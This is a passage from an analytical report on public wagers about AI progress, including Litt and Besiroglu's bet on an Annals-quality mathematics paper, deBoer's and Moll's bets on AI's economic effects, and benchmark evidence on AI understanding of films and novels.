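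These doubts are reasonable, but eight successes would still be hard to dismiss. They would include at least one piece of prize-level work and most of a list that ranges from comedy to law, and the limit on tailoring would rule out the crudest ways of gaming the tasks. The objection about difficulty is more serious because it affects what people could conclude if Marcus won. If AI completes seven tasks by the end of 2027 and misses only the three prizes, he will win the bet, even though the seven successes would count against the view that deep learning had hit a wall.

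## Bets on AI in mathematics, 2022 to 2026

Only one of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage is purely mathematical, but other people have also bet on AI in mathematics. Mathematics suits wagers because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, even if they disagree about how much it matters. The best documented of these bets dates from March 2025, when Daniel Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers good enough for a top journal. Litt is the Toronto mathematician whose concerns led Marcus and Brundage to soften their proof task. He conceded the bet in August 2026. An earlier bet was about a contest for high school students.

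### A gold medal by 2026

In 2023 Michael Vassar, a former president of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bet that no AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. His opponent, whom Vassar addresses as Kelvin, described the bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Kelvin mentions no odds, so Vassar presumably staked $500 too. The conditions were close to those of a Metaculus question, except that the AI did not have to be open-source. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed to settle any dispute.

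Kelvin wanted people to commit to a view. He suspected that many had never thought hard about whether AI could learn to reason, and would accept a gold medal without surprise when it came. If AI did not even come close, he said, he would conclude that search methods like those that had worked so well in Go were much harder to apply to mathematics than he had thought, and that superintelligence was further away.

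Some well-known forecasters had thought an AI gold far less likely than the 50 percent chance needed to break even on a bet at equal stakes. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI gold by the end of 2025 above 16 percent, while Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put it below 8 percent. At a 16 percent chance, Kelvin's bet would have had an expected loss of $340.

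He appears to have won, since OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, before the deadline on any reading of "by 2026". The result also favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's, since Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability. Neither Kelvin nor Vassar seems to have announced a settlement. They could still dispute whether the models met the Metaculus conditions, which restrict what the AI may have trained on.

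Readers of Kelvin's post disagreed about what a gold medal would mean. One thought that proving a major theorem took quite different abilities from solving olympiad problems. A former member of South Korea's team pointed out that olympiad problems have to be solvable within a time limit, usually in under a page, and that contestants know a proof exists. Researchers often have to find out first whether the statement is true. Someone replied that this only doubles the work for a machine, which can look for a proof and a disproof in parallel. Another reader rated the difficulty of an ordinary high school problem at 1, an olympiad problem at 100, typical research at 10,000 and the hardest research at a million.

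Litt took a similar view in July 2025, in remarks that Willison (2025) reprinted. He called the gold medals immensely impressive, but noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. On whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was now clearly on the horizon, he wrote "Obviously not," but added that some or all of the remaining obstacles might be solved soon. AI proved the hypothesis 16 months after his remarks.

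### Three to one against an *Annals* paper

On March 9, 2025, Litt joked about AI hype on X, posting that AI would soon smell flowers for people, better than they ever could, and would be the flower too. In the discussion that followed, he said that models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades, so his skepticism was about the timing. Tamay Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet, as Litt told Be Giant. In 2022, Besiroglu and Barnett had bet against rapid progress and lost. By 2025, Besiroglu had co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI.

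The two men worked out the terms on X, and Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, wrote them down for a Manifold market:

- By March 2030, the best AI models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in the field, in 2025.
- The AI must do new research autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance.
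- It may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, with no adjustment for inflation.
- Litt decides whether it has succeeded.

Litt risked $750 to win $250, so he needed at least a 75 percent chance of winning to break even, which implies he gave AI at most a 25 percent chance. New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) reported this as a wager that there was "only a 25 per cent chance", which treats the upper limit as his estimate. Litt wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

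The $100,000 limit was Litt's rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. One Manifold trader calculated that, at that price, AI could match the journal's annual output of about 40 papers for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce 100 times as much, which the trader thought would be worth more than all the mathematics that people do in a year. The trader concluded that if Besiroglu won, runaway AI progress would basically be under way by 2030. The arithmetic is right, but the trader assumed that a system able to write some *Annals* papers could write 4,000 of them.

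Another reader asked whether a single paper would be enough. Besiroglu answered by posting ChatGPT's interpretation of the terms. Litt replied that the AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, because the bet was a proxy for whether the best models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians at research. He would make an exception for something as big as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

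Repeatability also affects the budget. If a system spent $100,000 on each attempt and one attempt in 20 succeeded, each good paper would cost $2 million on average. One commenter on Manifold took the limit to mean the average cost of a success, which would rule out such a system, but Besiroglu does not appear to have confirmed this.

Litt was both a party to the bet and its only judge. Unlike Barnett in the bet with Caplan, Besiroglu had no right of appeal. The arrangement was practical because only an expert could judge whether a number theory paper was good enough, and Litt works in the field. He also said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. An independent number theorist would still have been a better choice, because nobody could have known in 2025 how well Litt would keep to that.

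Traders on Manifold at one point gave Besiroglu's side a 63 percent chance of winning. At that probability, Litt's expected loss was $380. One trader put the chance in single digits, saying that public models made serious mistakes whenever a question was not in some sense standard.

### Litt changes his mind

Litt was still unimpressed by AI's mathematical research at the start of 2026. He gave his views in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, published as *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) dates to that January. He said that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or medium olympiad problem, and he doubted that the tools had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. He said models were especially weak in his own fields, number theory and algebraic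 geometry, and failed essentially every time they were asked to search for interesting examples in algebraic geometry.

The bet was about a subject in which AI was doing badly, which helped Litt. But his explanation for the weakness should already have worried him. He thought the main obstacle was that no model could carry out a task that takes a person six months, and he did not think this limitation was specific to mathematics. He said he would not be surprised if models also started doing high-quality research once they could do software projects of that length. His bet therefore depended partly on how quickly AI learned to do long tasks of any kind, which developers had strong commercial reasons to work on.

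An experiment called First Proof changed his mind within weeks. Its 11 organizers took ten lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a theorem) from their own unreleased papers and gave anyone, including AI companies, a week to prove them. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model apparently proved five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Together the two solved as many as eight, at least partially. The best public models had solved two in the organizers' own trials, and outside groups that combined several models added only one more.

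Because the proofs were unpublished, the models could not have found them in their training data. But the test did not rule out human help, and proving a lemma is a much smaller achievement than writing a paper. Google said nobody had intervened in its system's work. For the second round, the organizers planned to run any unreleased models themselves.

"The performance was higher than I expected," Litt told Howlett. The results prompted him to write a long essay that February, in which he said, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He wrote that he had been slowly shortening his timelines for a year, and that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He thought this misjudgment had shown more in the tone of his earlier comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious. That seems a fair description of the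 Epoch AI interview, in which he acknowledged that the obstacles might fall but sounded as if he didn't expect them to.

For the bet to make sense, Litt must have put his chance of winning above 75 percent in March 2025. By February 2026 he must have put it below 50 percent. But he had not concluded that AI was already good at research. In March 2026 he complained to Howlett that the models in First Proof had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", sometimes with a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. He also said he expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years' time, with AI's help.

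By May, an amateur named Liam Price had used ChatGPT to solve a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1966. Litt called the solution "reasonably interesting" and rated it above AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), he comes across as fairly unimpressed by the results so far but convinced that the skeptics were wrong about the future. He was puzzled that AI was not already making big discoveries, since the models could draw on more mathematics than any human knows, reason well and work without rest. At that time they could write proofs of three or four pages at most, while a trader on Manifold had assumed that an *Annals* paper would need more than 25 pages.

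### An early concession

The big discoveries began that July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial maps have inverses. The company's Fable model had found it. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Litt posted at two in the morning that he could not stop laughing. One mathematician cautioned that finding the counterexample had taken more than a one-line prompt.

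On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results from its new model, Astra, including significant advances on several long-standing problems. Litt called them solutions to "pretty interesting open questions". He conceded the bet within days, less than 18 months after making it and more than three years before the deadline.

*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) points out that Anthropic soon reproduced many of the results OpenAI had announced. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's results depended on undisclosed human help, a concern traders had raised about any company's claim to have met the bet's terms. But it is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be, because Anthropic's researchers already knew that an AI could solve those problems. Litt remarked that this knowledge was one of the few useful things the duplicated work provided.

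None of this formally met the condition. Litt told Be Giant that it "still has not happened", though he expected it to happen very soon. One paper, announced that August, may have come close. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that an unreleased Claude model had written up significant progress on a number theory question about the distribution of primes. Litt does not appear to have said whether he thought the paper was good enough for the *Annals*.

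Litt's concession was therefore a forecast, much like Barnett's in 2023. It also cost him little. If he thought he still had a 5 percent chance of winning, paying in August 2026 meant giving up only $50 in expected value, plus the use of $750 for another three and a half years. A reputation for admitting mistakes is probably worth more than that to someone who comments publicly on AI. But Litt was the judge, and he could have made Besiroglu wait until 2030.

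### Where Litt thinks he went wrong

Litt's simplest mistake was to underestimate how fast the models would improve. In 2025 they already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person, and he reasoned that a human with that much knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good work. Since the models weren't, he concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. They acquired some of these much more easily than he expected. Others were unnecessary, because superhuman knowledge could make up for their absence.

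His other mistake, which affects what the bet can show, was to imagine that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. By August 2026 he thought this was "definitely not true". AI's high-quality work covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do, though he said this might change within a year.

He had anticipated this problem in 2025, when he wrote on Manifold that he was not sure how to rule if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, and that he hoped the outcome would be clearer. Another trader had suggested that some parts of mathematics were like chess and others weren't. The terms did not say how wide a range of papers the AI had to produce, so Besiroglu could win on a narrow set even if it remained unclear whether AI had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians.

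The bettors could have reduced the problem by having someone else choose the topics. If an independent number theorist had picked ten areas and the AI had to write a good paper in at least seven, a win would have been much better evidence on the larger question. Judging that bet would also have been far more expensive, particularly relative to stakes of $750 and $250.

Originality is a further complication. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk at an OpenAI summit that August, Litt noted that some of AI's autonomous results had a "last mile" flavour, meaning that they finished off a problem after deep recent work by other people. Such a paper could still be good enough for the *Annals*, since human mathematicians also build on each other's work. But a system that wrote only papers like that would depend on humans to bring problems within its reach.

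A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) wrote that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions" and that he expected the trend to continue for another year, though he found this hard to imagine. He thought they were arguably still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. He also wrote that existing systems could produce relatively high-quality results for a few dollars each. "Relatively high-quality" is a lower standard than the *Annals*, but the cost is also far below the $100,000 per paper that the bet allowed.

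### The autumn results and an undocumented exchange

Litt does not appear to have commented publicly on the bet since the results of November 2026. The most relevant of these is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had given as an example of a single achievement that would be enough if an AI managed it autonomously. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, and *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes his statement that he "guided us to the right situation" before Claude outpaced him. That sounds like the detailed guidance that the bet ruled out. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, however, came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Litt has already conceded, so he no longer has to decide whether any of these results would count.

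In the same month as OpenAI's release, Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who works on AI for mathematics, revived an October 2022 exchange with Marcus. Its terms are not publicly documented, so outsiders cannot fairly say which of them won.

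## Bets on economic effects instead of abilities, 2026

Two prominent wagers in 2026 were about AI's effect on the economy rather than what it could write, which was the subject of Litt and Besiroglu's bet. In February the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still be basically normal three years later. In August five people put up a total of $300,000 on whether the economy would soon grow about seven times faster than usual.

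Most of these bettors are not deep learning skeptics. DeBoer may be, since Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) places him among those who think of AI as a glorified next-word predictor. The others who bet against dramatic change committed only to a view about the economy, which someone can hold while expecting neural networks to keep improving.

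### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

DeBoer wanted to avoid terms like "AGI" and "the Singularity", which he thought let people change the criteria endlessly. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer wrote that economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable". If AI was about to revolutionize everything, the statistics ought to show mass job losses, leaps in productivity or collapsing pay for office work. He chose Alexander partly because Alexander is interested in prediction markets, which are based on the idea that people forecast better when they have money at stake.

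DeBoer would win only if seventeen conditions were all true on February 14, 2029. He mentioned no odds, so the stakes were presumably equal. The table lists each condition with the chance that traders gave it in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. Changes are measured from February 2026.

| Condition | Chance it holds |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labor force | 87% |
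| No single occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% lower and 35% higher | 86% |
| Productivity growth has not exceeded 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% lower and 225% higher | 87% |
| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
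| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| Professional and business services employment is down by at most 35% | 87% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by at most 45% | 85% |
| The real median wage in computing and mathematical jobs is down by at most 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school diploma | 87% |
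| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

Many readers thought the limits were absurdly wide. The economy could grow by an extraordinary 10 percent a year for three years, and deBoer would still count it as normal. A commenter on Kling's post, apparently deBoer, defended the 18 percent limit on unemployment by pointing out that the rate had reached 15 percent only about five years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI. He said it was hard to choose limits that would not make him lose because of some other catastrophe.

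In May 2025, Vasco Grilo made a bet with a lower limit, described in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (2025). Grilo agreed to donate $2,000 if US unemployment averages more than 8 percent in 2027, and David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record, will donate $1,000 if it doesn't. Unemployment averaged more than 8 percent for several years after the 2008 financial crisis, so Manheim could win because of a deep recession unrelated to AI.

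DeBoer was much less careful with the condition on job categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts American jobs, divides them into a few broad groups and hundreds of narrow occupations, and deBoer did not say which he meant. Kling worried that some tiny occupation might go from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 and lose deBoer the bet. In *zeshen's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every other condition but not on this one, for much the same reason. One trader on Manifold suggested interpreters and translators as a candidate. If deBoer lost that way while the other sixteen conditions held, most people would say he had been right about the economy.

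### The chance that all seventeen hold

If each condition independently had a 99 percent chance of holding, the chance that all seventeen held would be 0.99^17, or about 84 percent. If each had a 95 percent chance, it would be 42 percent, and deBoer would be more likely to lose than win.

Multiplying the seventeen chances in the table gives about 8 percent, but traders in a separate Manifold market, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, put the chance that all the conditions would hold at about 60 percent. Both figures can be reasonable because the conditions are far from independent. If AI replaced a large share of office workers, unemployment would rise, and professional employment and wages would fall with it. If it didn't, nearly all the conditions would probably hold.

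Even if the conditions are correlated, the chance that all of them hold can't exceed 71 percent, the chance that the least likely one, on job categories, does. On these figures, that loosely worded condition accounts for 29 of deBoer's 40 percentage points of risk.

Some of the prices are probably too low. A trader who buys a near-certain condition at 92 percent ties up play money for three years to earn about 9 percent, so few people will bother to push the price to 99 percent. One trader thought every condition except the job categories had at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing. But Kling independently gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning.

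### Alexander's answer

Alexander, who had won his bet on image models the year before, declined. Precariat Musings quotes him as replying that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that effects this profound might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036.

In an interview that month, deBoer accused Alexander of making an extravagant claim and retreating to a narrower one under pressure. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer thought anyone who believed the predictions should not find 18 percent unemployment extravagant. That is a fair challenge to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had just predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. It is less fair to Alexander, because at equal stakes he needed a better than 50 percent chance that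 at least one condition would fail to expect a profit. If he had agreed with the traders' 40 percent, he could have expected to lose $1,000.

Alexander later published the figures behind his answer in *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He also estimated the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do those jobs and actually doing half of them, giving a 25 percent chance that it would be under three years and a 50 percent chance that it would be under ten. He reasoned that personal computers took about 20 years to spread, but that AI had spread faster so far and might eventually manage its own introduction, although regulation could slow it down.

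A reader at Astral Codex Ten who gave AGI a 25 percent chance by the end of 2027 offered deBoer three-to-one odds that knowledge-work employment would not be collapsing by then. Another reader pointed out that a collapse would also require AGI to be adopted quickly. Multiplying a 25 percent chance of each gives about a 6 percent chance that half of knowledge-work employment would collapse by 2030, and deBoer's deadline was earlier than that.

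The 2036 counteroffer, however, was effectively a different bet. If the percentages stayed the same, growth of just over 3 percent a year would break the GDP condition within a decade, even without AI. DeBoer would have needed to widen the limits before accepting. The two men do not appear to have agreed on terms since.

### The $300,000 growth bet

The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the August bet in a post on X on August 14, and within two days he and Andrew Ho had agreed terms with the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out a single condition. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if US real GDP per head rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. According to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, GDP per head grew by roughly 2 percent a year over the 20th century.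 At that rate, growth of 15 percent would take about seven years.

The wager consists of three separate bets:

| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so its break-even probability is 60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000), or 20 percent. To expect a profit, Moll and Ho need to be more than 80 percent sure that no such year will come. Someone who thought fast growth had a 30 percent chance would expect the fast-growth side to gain $30,000 on average, though it would probably lose.

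The 20 percent that the agreement calls the "implied probability" of fast growth is only the point dividing the two sides' beliefs, with MacAskill's estimate above it and Moll's below. It also isn't quite right for MacAskill, because he pays Moll $10,000 in cash if he loses, but if he wins, Moll gives the $40,000 to a charity of Moll's choosing that works on AI safety or other existential risks. If MacAskill valued a dollar to that charity at only half a dollar of his own, his break-even probability would be 10,000 / (10,000 + 20,000), or 33 percent. He may well value the two about equally, since he co-founded an organization that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

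Two clauses guard against misleading figures for GDP per head. Moll posted one that measures growth from the previous peak, which must be at least a year old. If GDP per head fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and returned to 100 a year later, the bet would count that rise of nearly 18 percent as zero growth. MacAskill posted the other, which excludes AI systems from the population even if official statistics come to include them. Otherwise, counting billions of AI workers could make a country's GDP per head very low despite enormous output.

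The bet settles as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter, but a later estimate decides close calls. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the winners must trust the losers to pay. That matters more for Albanie and Cohen, since Ho would owe each of them $100,000. The payments rise with consumer prices, but $100,000 would probably still matter less to the winners if the country had suddenly become much richer.

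One of Marginal Revolution's economists sided with Moll in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) but called the disagreement genuine. Losing this bet would hurt most people financially, unlike losing the $250 that Besiroglu risked against Litt. In December 2026, the bet had just over seven years left.

### Caplan's bets on growth

Bryan Caplan had made similar bets earlier. In 2023, while his exam bet with Matthew Barnett was going badly, he bet Barnett that the world economy would not grow 30 percent beyond its previous peak in any year before 2043. Caplan risked $2,000 against Barnett's $500, so Barnett needed the same 20 percent chance of winning to break even. Caplan explained in *Explosive Growth Bet* that they set the stakes in units of the S&P 500 because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right.

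Barnett argued that developers can copy software cheaply, so a workforce of AIs could grow far faster than a human one and invent things as it grew. Caplan answered that hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, would get in the way. He asked how world output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to collect the right building permits. That is a good question about doubling, but Barnett needed growth of only 30 percent in a year to win the bet.

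In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and Caplan is the judge. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined probability of the two outcomes is 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17 percent. Output would have to grow by an average of about 7 percent a year to reach four times its 2024 level by 2044. At 3 percent a year, it would be 1.8 times as large.

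Caplan promised to judge what the economy really produces, even if official statistics miss it. His example was AI systems building things in outer space that no human buys or uses. But according to a reply on his blog, Bet On It, extra output counts only if people want it, so a thousandfold increase in zucchini would mostly not help Karnofsky. The two rules conflict if AIs produce a great deal for their own purposes, which is one of the cases Karnofsky had in mind.

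### A clearer test, or a different one

DeBoer's argument that economic measures make a clearer test fits the Moll bet well. Anyone can look up GDP per head, while Marcus and Brundage still have to find judges who can recognize a Pulitzer-calibre novel. Companies can also train a model for a benchmark much more easily than they can raise national income by 15 percent.

But it is easier to tell from statistics what happened to the economy than why. A reader at Astral Codex Ten noted that several of deBoer's conditions could fail regardless of AI. Moll's bet mostly avoids this problem because its threshold is so high that hardly anything except AI could meet it. The drawback is that 8 percent growth, which would be astonishing, would count the same as 2 percent.

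There is good evidence that AI's abilities and its economic effects are separate questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public, asking for forecasts under several scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can write Pulitzer-calibre books. Even then, economists expected GDP to grow only about 3.5 percent a year. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. The economists were much less sure of their forecasts in the rapid scenario, so many of them may still give explosive growth some chance.

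An economist who accepted both the rapid scenario and that growth forecast could consistently bet on Brundage to beat Marcus and on Moll to beat MacAskill. The person more impressed by AI can even be the one who bets against fast growth. Suppose Ana gives AI an 80 percent chance of reaching the rapid scenario but thinks a 15 percent year would follow only one time in ten. Her chance of fast growth is 8 percent, and she should side with Moll. Ben gives the rapid scenario only a 40 percent chance but thinks fast growth would follow 60 percent of the time. His chance is 24 percent, and he should side with MacAskill. (Both are assuming that fast growth won't happen otherwise.)

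Kling thought deBoer would probably win the bet, but did not share his skepticism. He expected many or all of deBoer's limits to be crossed within six or eight years.

In the Moll bet, a year of 15 percent growth would be strong evidence that AI had become extremely capable. The absence of such a year would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of power plants could limit the economic effect of even a very capable system.

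Caplan bet against AI on his exams, saw GPT-4 get an A and then bet on the world economy. His original argument was that most new technologies fall far short of their promises, and world output is a better test of that than a labor economics midterm. A critic could still call the move to economic bets a retreat, on the grounds that skeptics used to list things AI could not do, and as the lists got shorter, some turned to GDP, which changes slowly and leaves them safe for years. Caplan's history seems to fit that account.

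The charge is stronger against deBoer. If he thinks language models only predict the next word, his conditions don't test that belief, because he would still win if AI learned to do almost any office job by 2029 but employers were slow to use it. But he told TBPN Digest's interviewer that the internet and smartphones had transformed daily life while productivity growth stayed about where it had been in the mid-1990s. The seventeen conditions are a reasonable test of whether AI will follow that pattern, at least for its first few years.

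## Where AI stood in December 2026 on the first six tasks of the Marcus-Brundage bet

On September 2, 2026, twenty months into his bet with Miles Brundage, Marcus wrote that the number of the bet's ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He mentioned this in passing while answering Elon Musk's latest prediction, and did not discuss the tasks individually.

Brundage needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so it can miss at most two of the first six. A task counts if about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work would be enough for AI to do it, so a fair tally requires estimating what the best systems could do with that much help.

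Published tests are an imperfect guide to what the best systems can do, because researchers often test small models, or open-weight ones that anyone can download, which are cheaper to run and easier to study. If such a model scores well on a task, the best systems can probably do it too, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they can't.

### Following a new film

The film task asks for answers about the characters, a summary free of invented events, and a sense of when to laugh.

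In *LF-VideoQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the bet's questions about characters. They chose 94 films released in 2023 or later, so that models were less likely to have read about them, and had a language model write 6,327 questions about what the characters know and believe. One asks how Logan's trust in Wade has changed by a late scene in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. A full answer must connect a promise at minute 35, an admission at minute 61 that the promise may be empty, and a scene at minute 112 in which Logan finds out that it was. Another model checked each answer against a list of claims it should contain.

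Given the pictures and subtitles, the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, included only 28 percent of the required claims in its answers. Even with the complete screenplay, the best result was 51 percent. Most of the lost marks were for omissions. The bet forbids making things up but not leaving things out, and Qwen3.6's answers from the video contradicted about 17 percent of the listed claims. Two people checked a sample of the questions but did not take the test, so the study has no comparison with an ordinary viewer, who would surely leave things out too.

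*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested both models and people on questions about 61 films from 1963 or earlier. Models have been trained on text about these old films, and three leading models answered about 40 percent of the original multiple-choice questions correctly from the title and year alone, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers removed questions until that advantage disappeared. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was given each full film with sound, answered 61 percent of the remaining 628 questions correctly. Members of the research team scored 82 percent on a sample of ten films, answering questions written by other members, and were free to rewatch scenes.

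The human score matters for the bet because a panel that allowed no wrong answers would also fail careful human viewers. Some of the questions also go well beyond the bet's wording. One is which side of the bars the camera is on when Hildy talks to Earl Williams in *His Girl Friday*, a detail few people could recall after seeing the film.

Longer films are harder for AI models. In *Video-HolmesV2* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 82.8 percent on videos of 10 to 20 minutes to 66.5 percent on films of 60 to 150 minutes. *NARU* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure for a later model on very long Japanese videos.

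| Test | Material | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaar and colleagues | 94 films from 2023 on | Qwen3.6 | 28% of required claims |
| Bamman and colleagues | 61 films up to 1963 | Gemini 3 Flash | 61.1% of questions |
| *Video-HolmesV2* | Films of 60 to 150 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5% of questions |
| *NARU* | Very long Japanese videos | Gemini 3 Flash | 76.2% of questions |

None of these was a leading model in December 2026. The scores show that feature-length films were difficult for cheap or older systems, but not how difficult they were for the best ones.

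*CineSubBench* (2026) includes two AI summaries of *Carol*, a 2015 film about a young photographer who falls in love with an older woman. Both models were given the film's English subtitles. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash described the central relationship correctly, but Meta's weaker Llama 4 Scout wrote that the young woman meets an older married man in a taxi. The bet's wording rules out invented details like this one. One film can't show how often models get the plot right or make things up, and *Carol* is not new.

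Part of the task is knowing when to laugh. *Timing in Stand-up Comedy* (2026) used recordings of 90 shows to predict whether the audience would start laughing within the next two seconds. The best clue was when the audience had last laughed. Given one moment just before a laugh and one not before a laugh, a program using only that clue picked out the first 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The comedian's words and movements added less than half a percentage point. The programs were probably missing a lot of jokes, but the result suggests that laughter depends heavily on the mood of the room. A panel would do better to ask the AI which scenes are funny, and why, than to check when it laughs.

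A team could use the bet's budget to run a leading model over each scene several times and check the summary against the film before submitting it. The resulting summary would probably satisfy most panels. The judges would still have to decide how many films to use and whether one invented detail makes an otherwise good summary a failure.

### Novels too new to have been memorized

A new novel should be easier than a new film, because the model gets the whole work as text. Testing is harder, since somebody has to read each book and write questions about it, so researchers look for shortcuts. *SagaScale* (2026) builds its questions from a novel's Wikipedia article and passages from the book. A model writes the questions, with instructions to keep them objective and answerable from the book alone.

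Using novels with detailed Wikipedia articles and asking objective questions are sensible choices for a large benchmark, but they suit the bet poorly. Models have usually read about such novels, and the bet calls for questions that go "beyond the literal text". An objective question might be which sister inherits the house, while the bet's wording suggests something more like why the other sister keeps offering to clean it.

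The 1,853 questions in *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) come closer to this. Each depends on how two or more distant parts of a book relate, and four in five span more than a quarter of the book. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions while reading the books chapter by chapter. Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.7 Sol then answered them independently, and each averaged 91.4 points. In head-to-head comparisons, Opus won 578 times, GPT won 561 times, and 714 were ties.

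Those are high marks, but the conditions were easy. The books are classics such as *A Christmas Carol* and *Black Beauty*, which must have appeared many times in both models' training data. GPT also received the sections needed to answer each question, so it did not have to find them.

The screenplay results from Shaar and colleagues are less encouraging, but more relevant in one way because the screenplays were new texts. The best model omitted about half of what a full answer required, even though a screenplay is much shorter than a novel. But that model was a fairly small open-weight one, and the questions required complete explanations of what a character knew at a given moment, which is a stricter standard than book groups usually apply.

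Of the tasks on the list, the one about novels is probably the one a leading model could most easily pass already. As early as December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 99 percent chance of passing the similar task in Marcus's offer to Musk. A panel could test a model fairly cheaply by choosing ten novels published in the month of the test, asking ordinary readers to write the questions, and having other readers answer them alongside the AI.

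The comparison with human readers would help the judges interpret "reliably". A model that answered each question correctly 98 percent of the time would have only a 55 percent chance of getting 30 in a row, so requiring it to do at least as well as the readers would be much fairer than requiring a perfect score.

### Obituaries without obvious hallucinations

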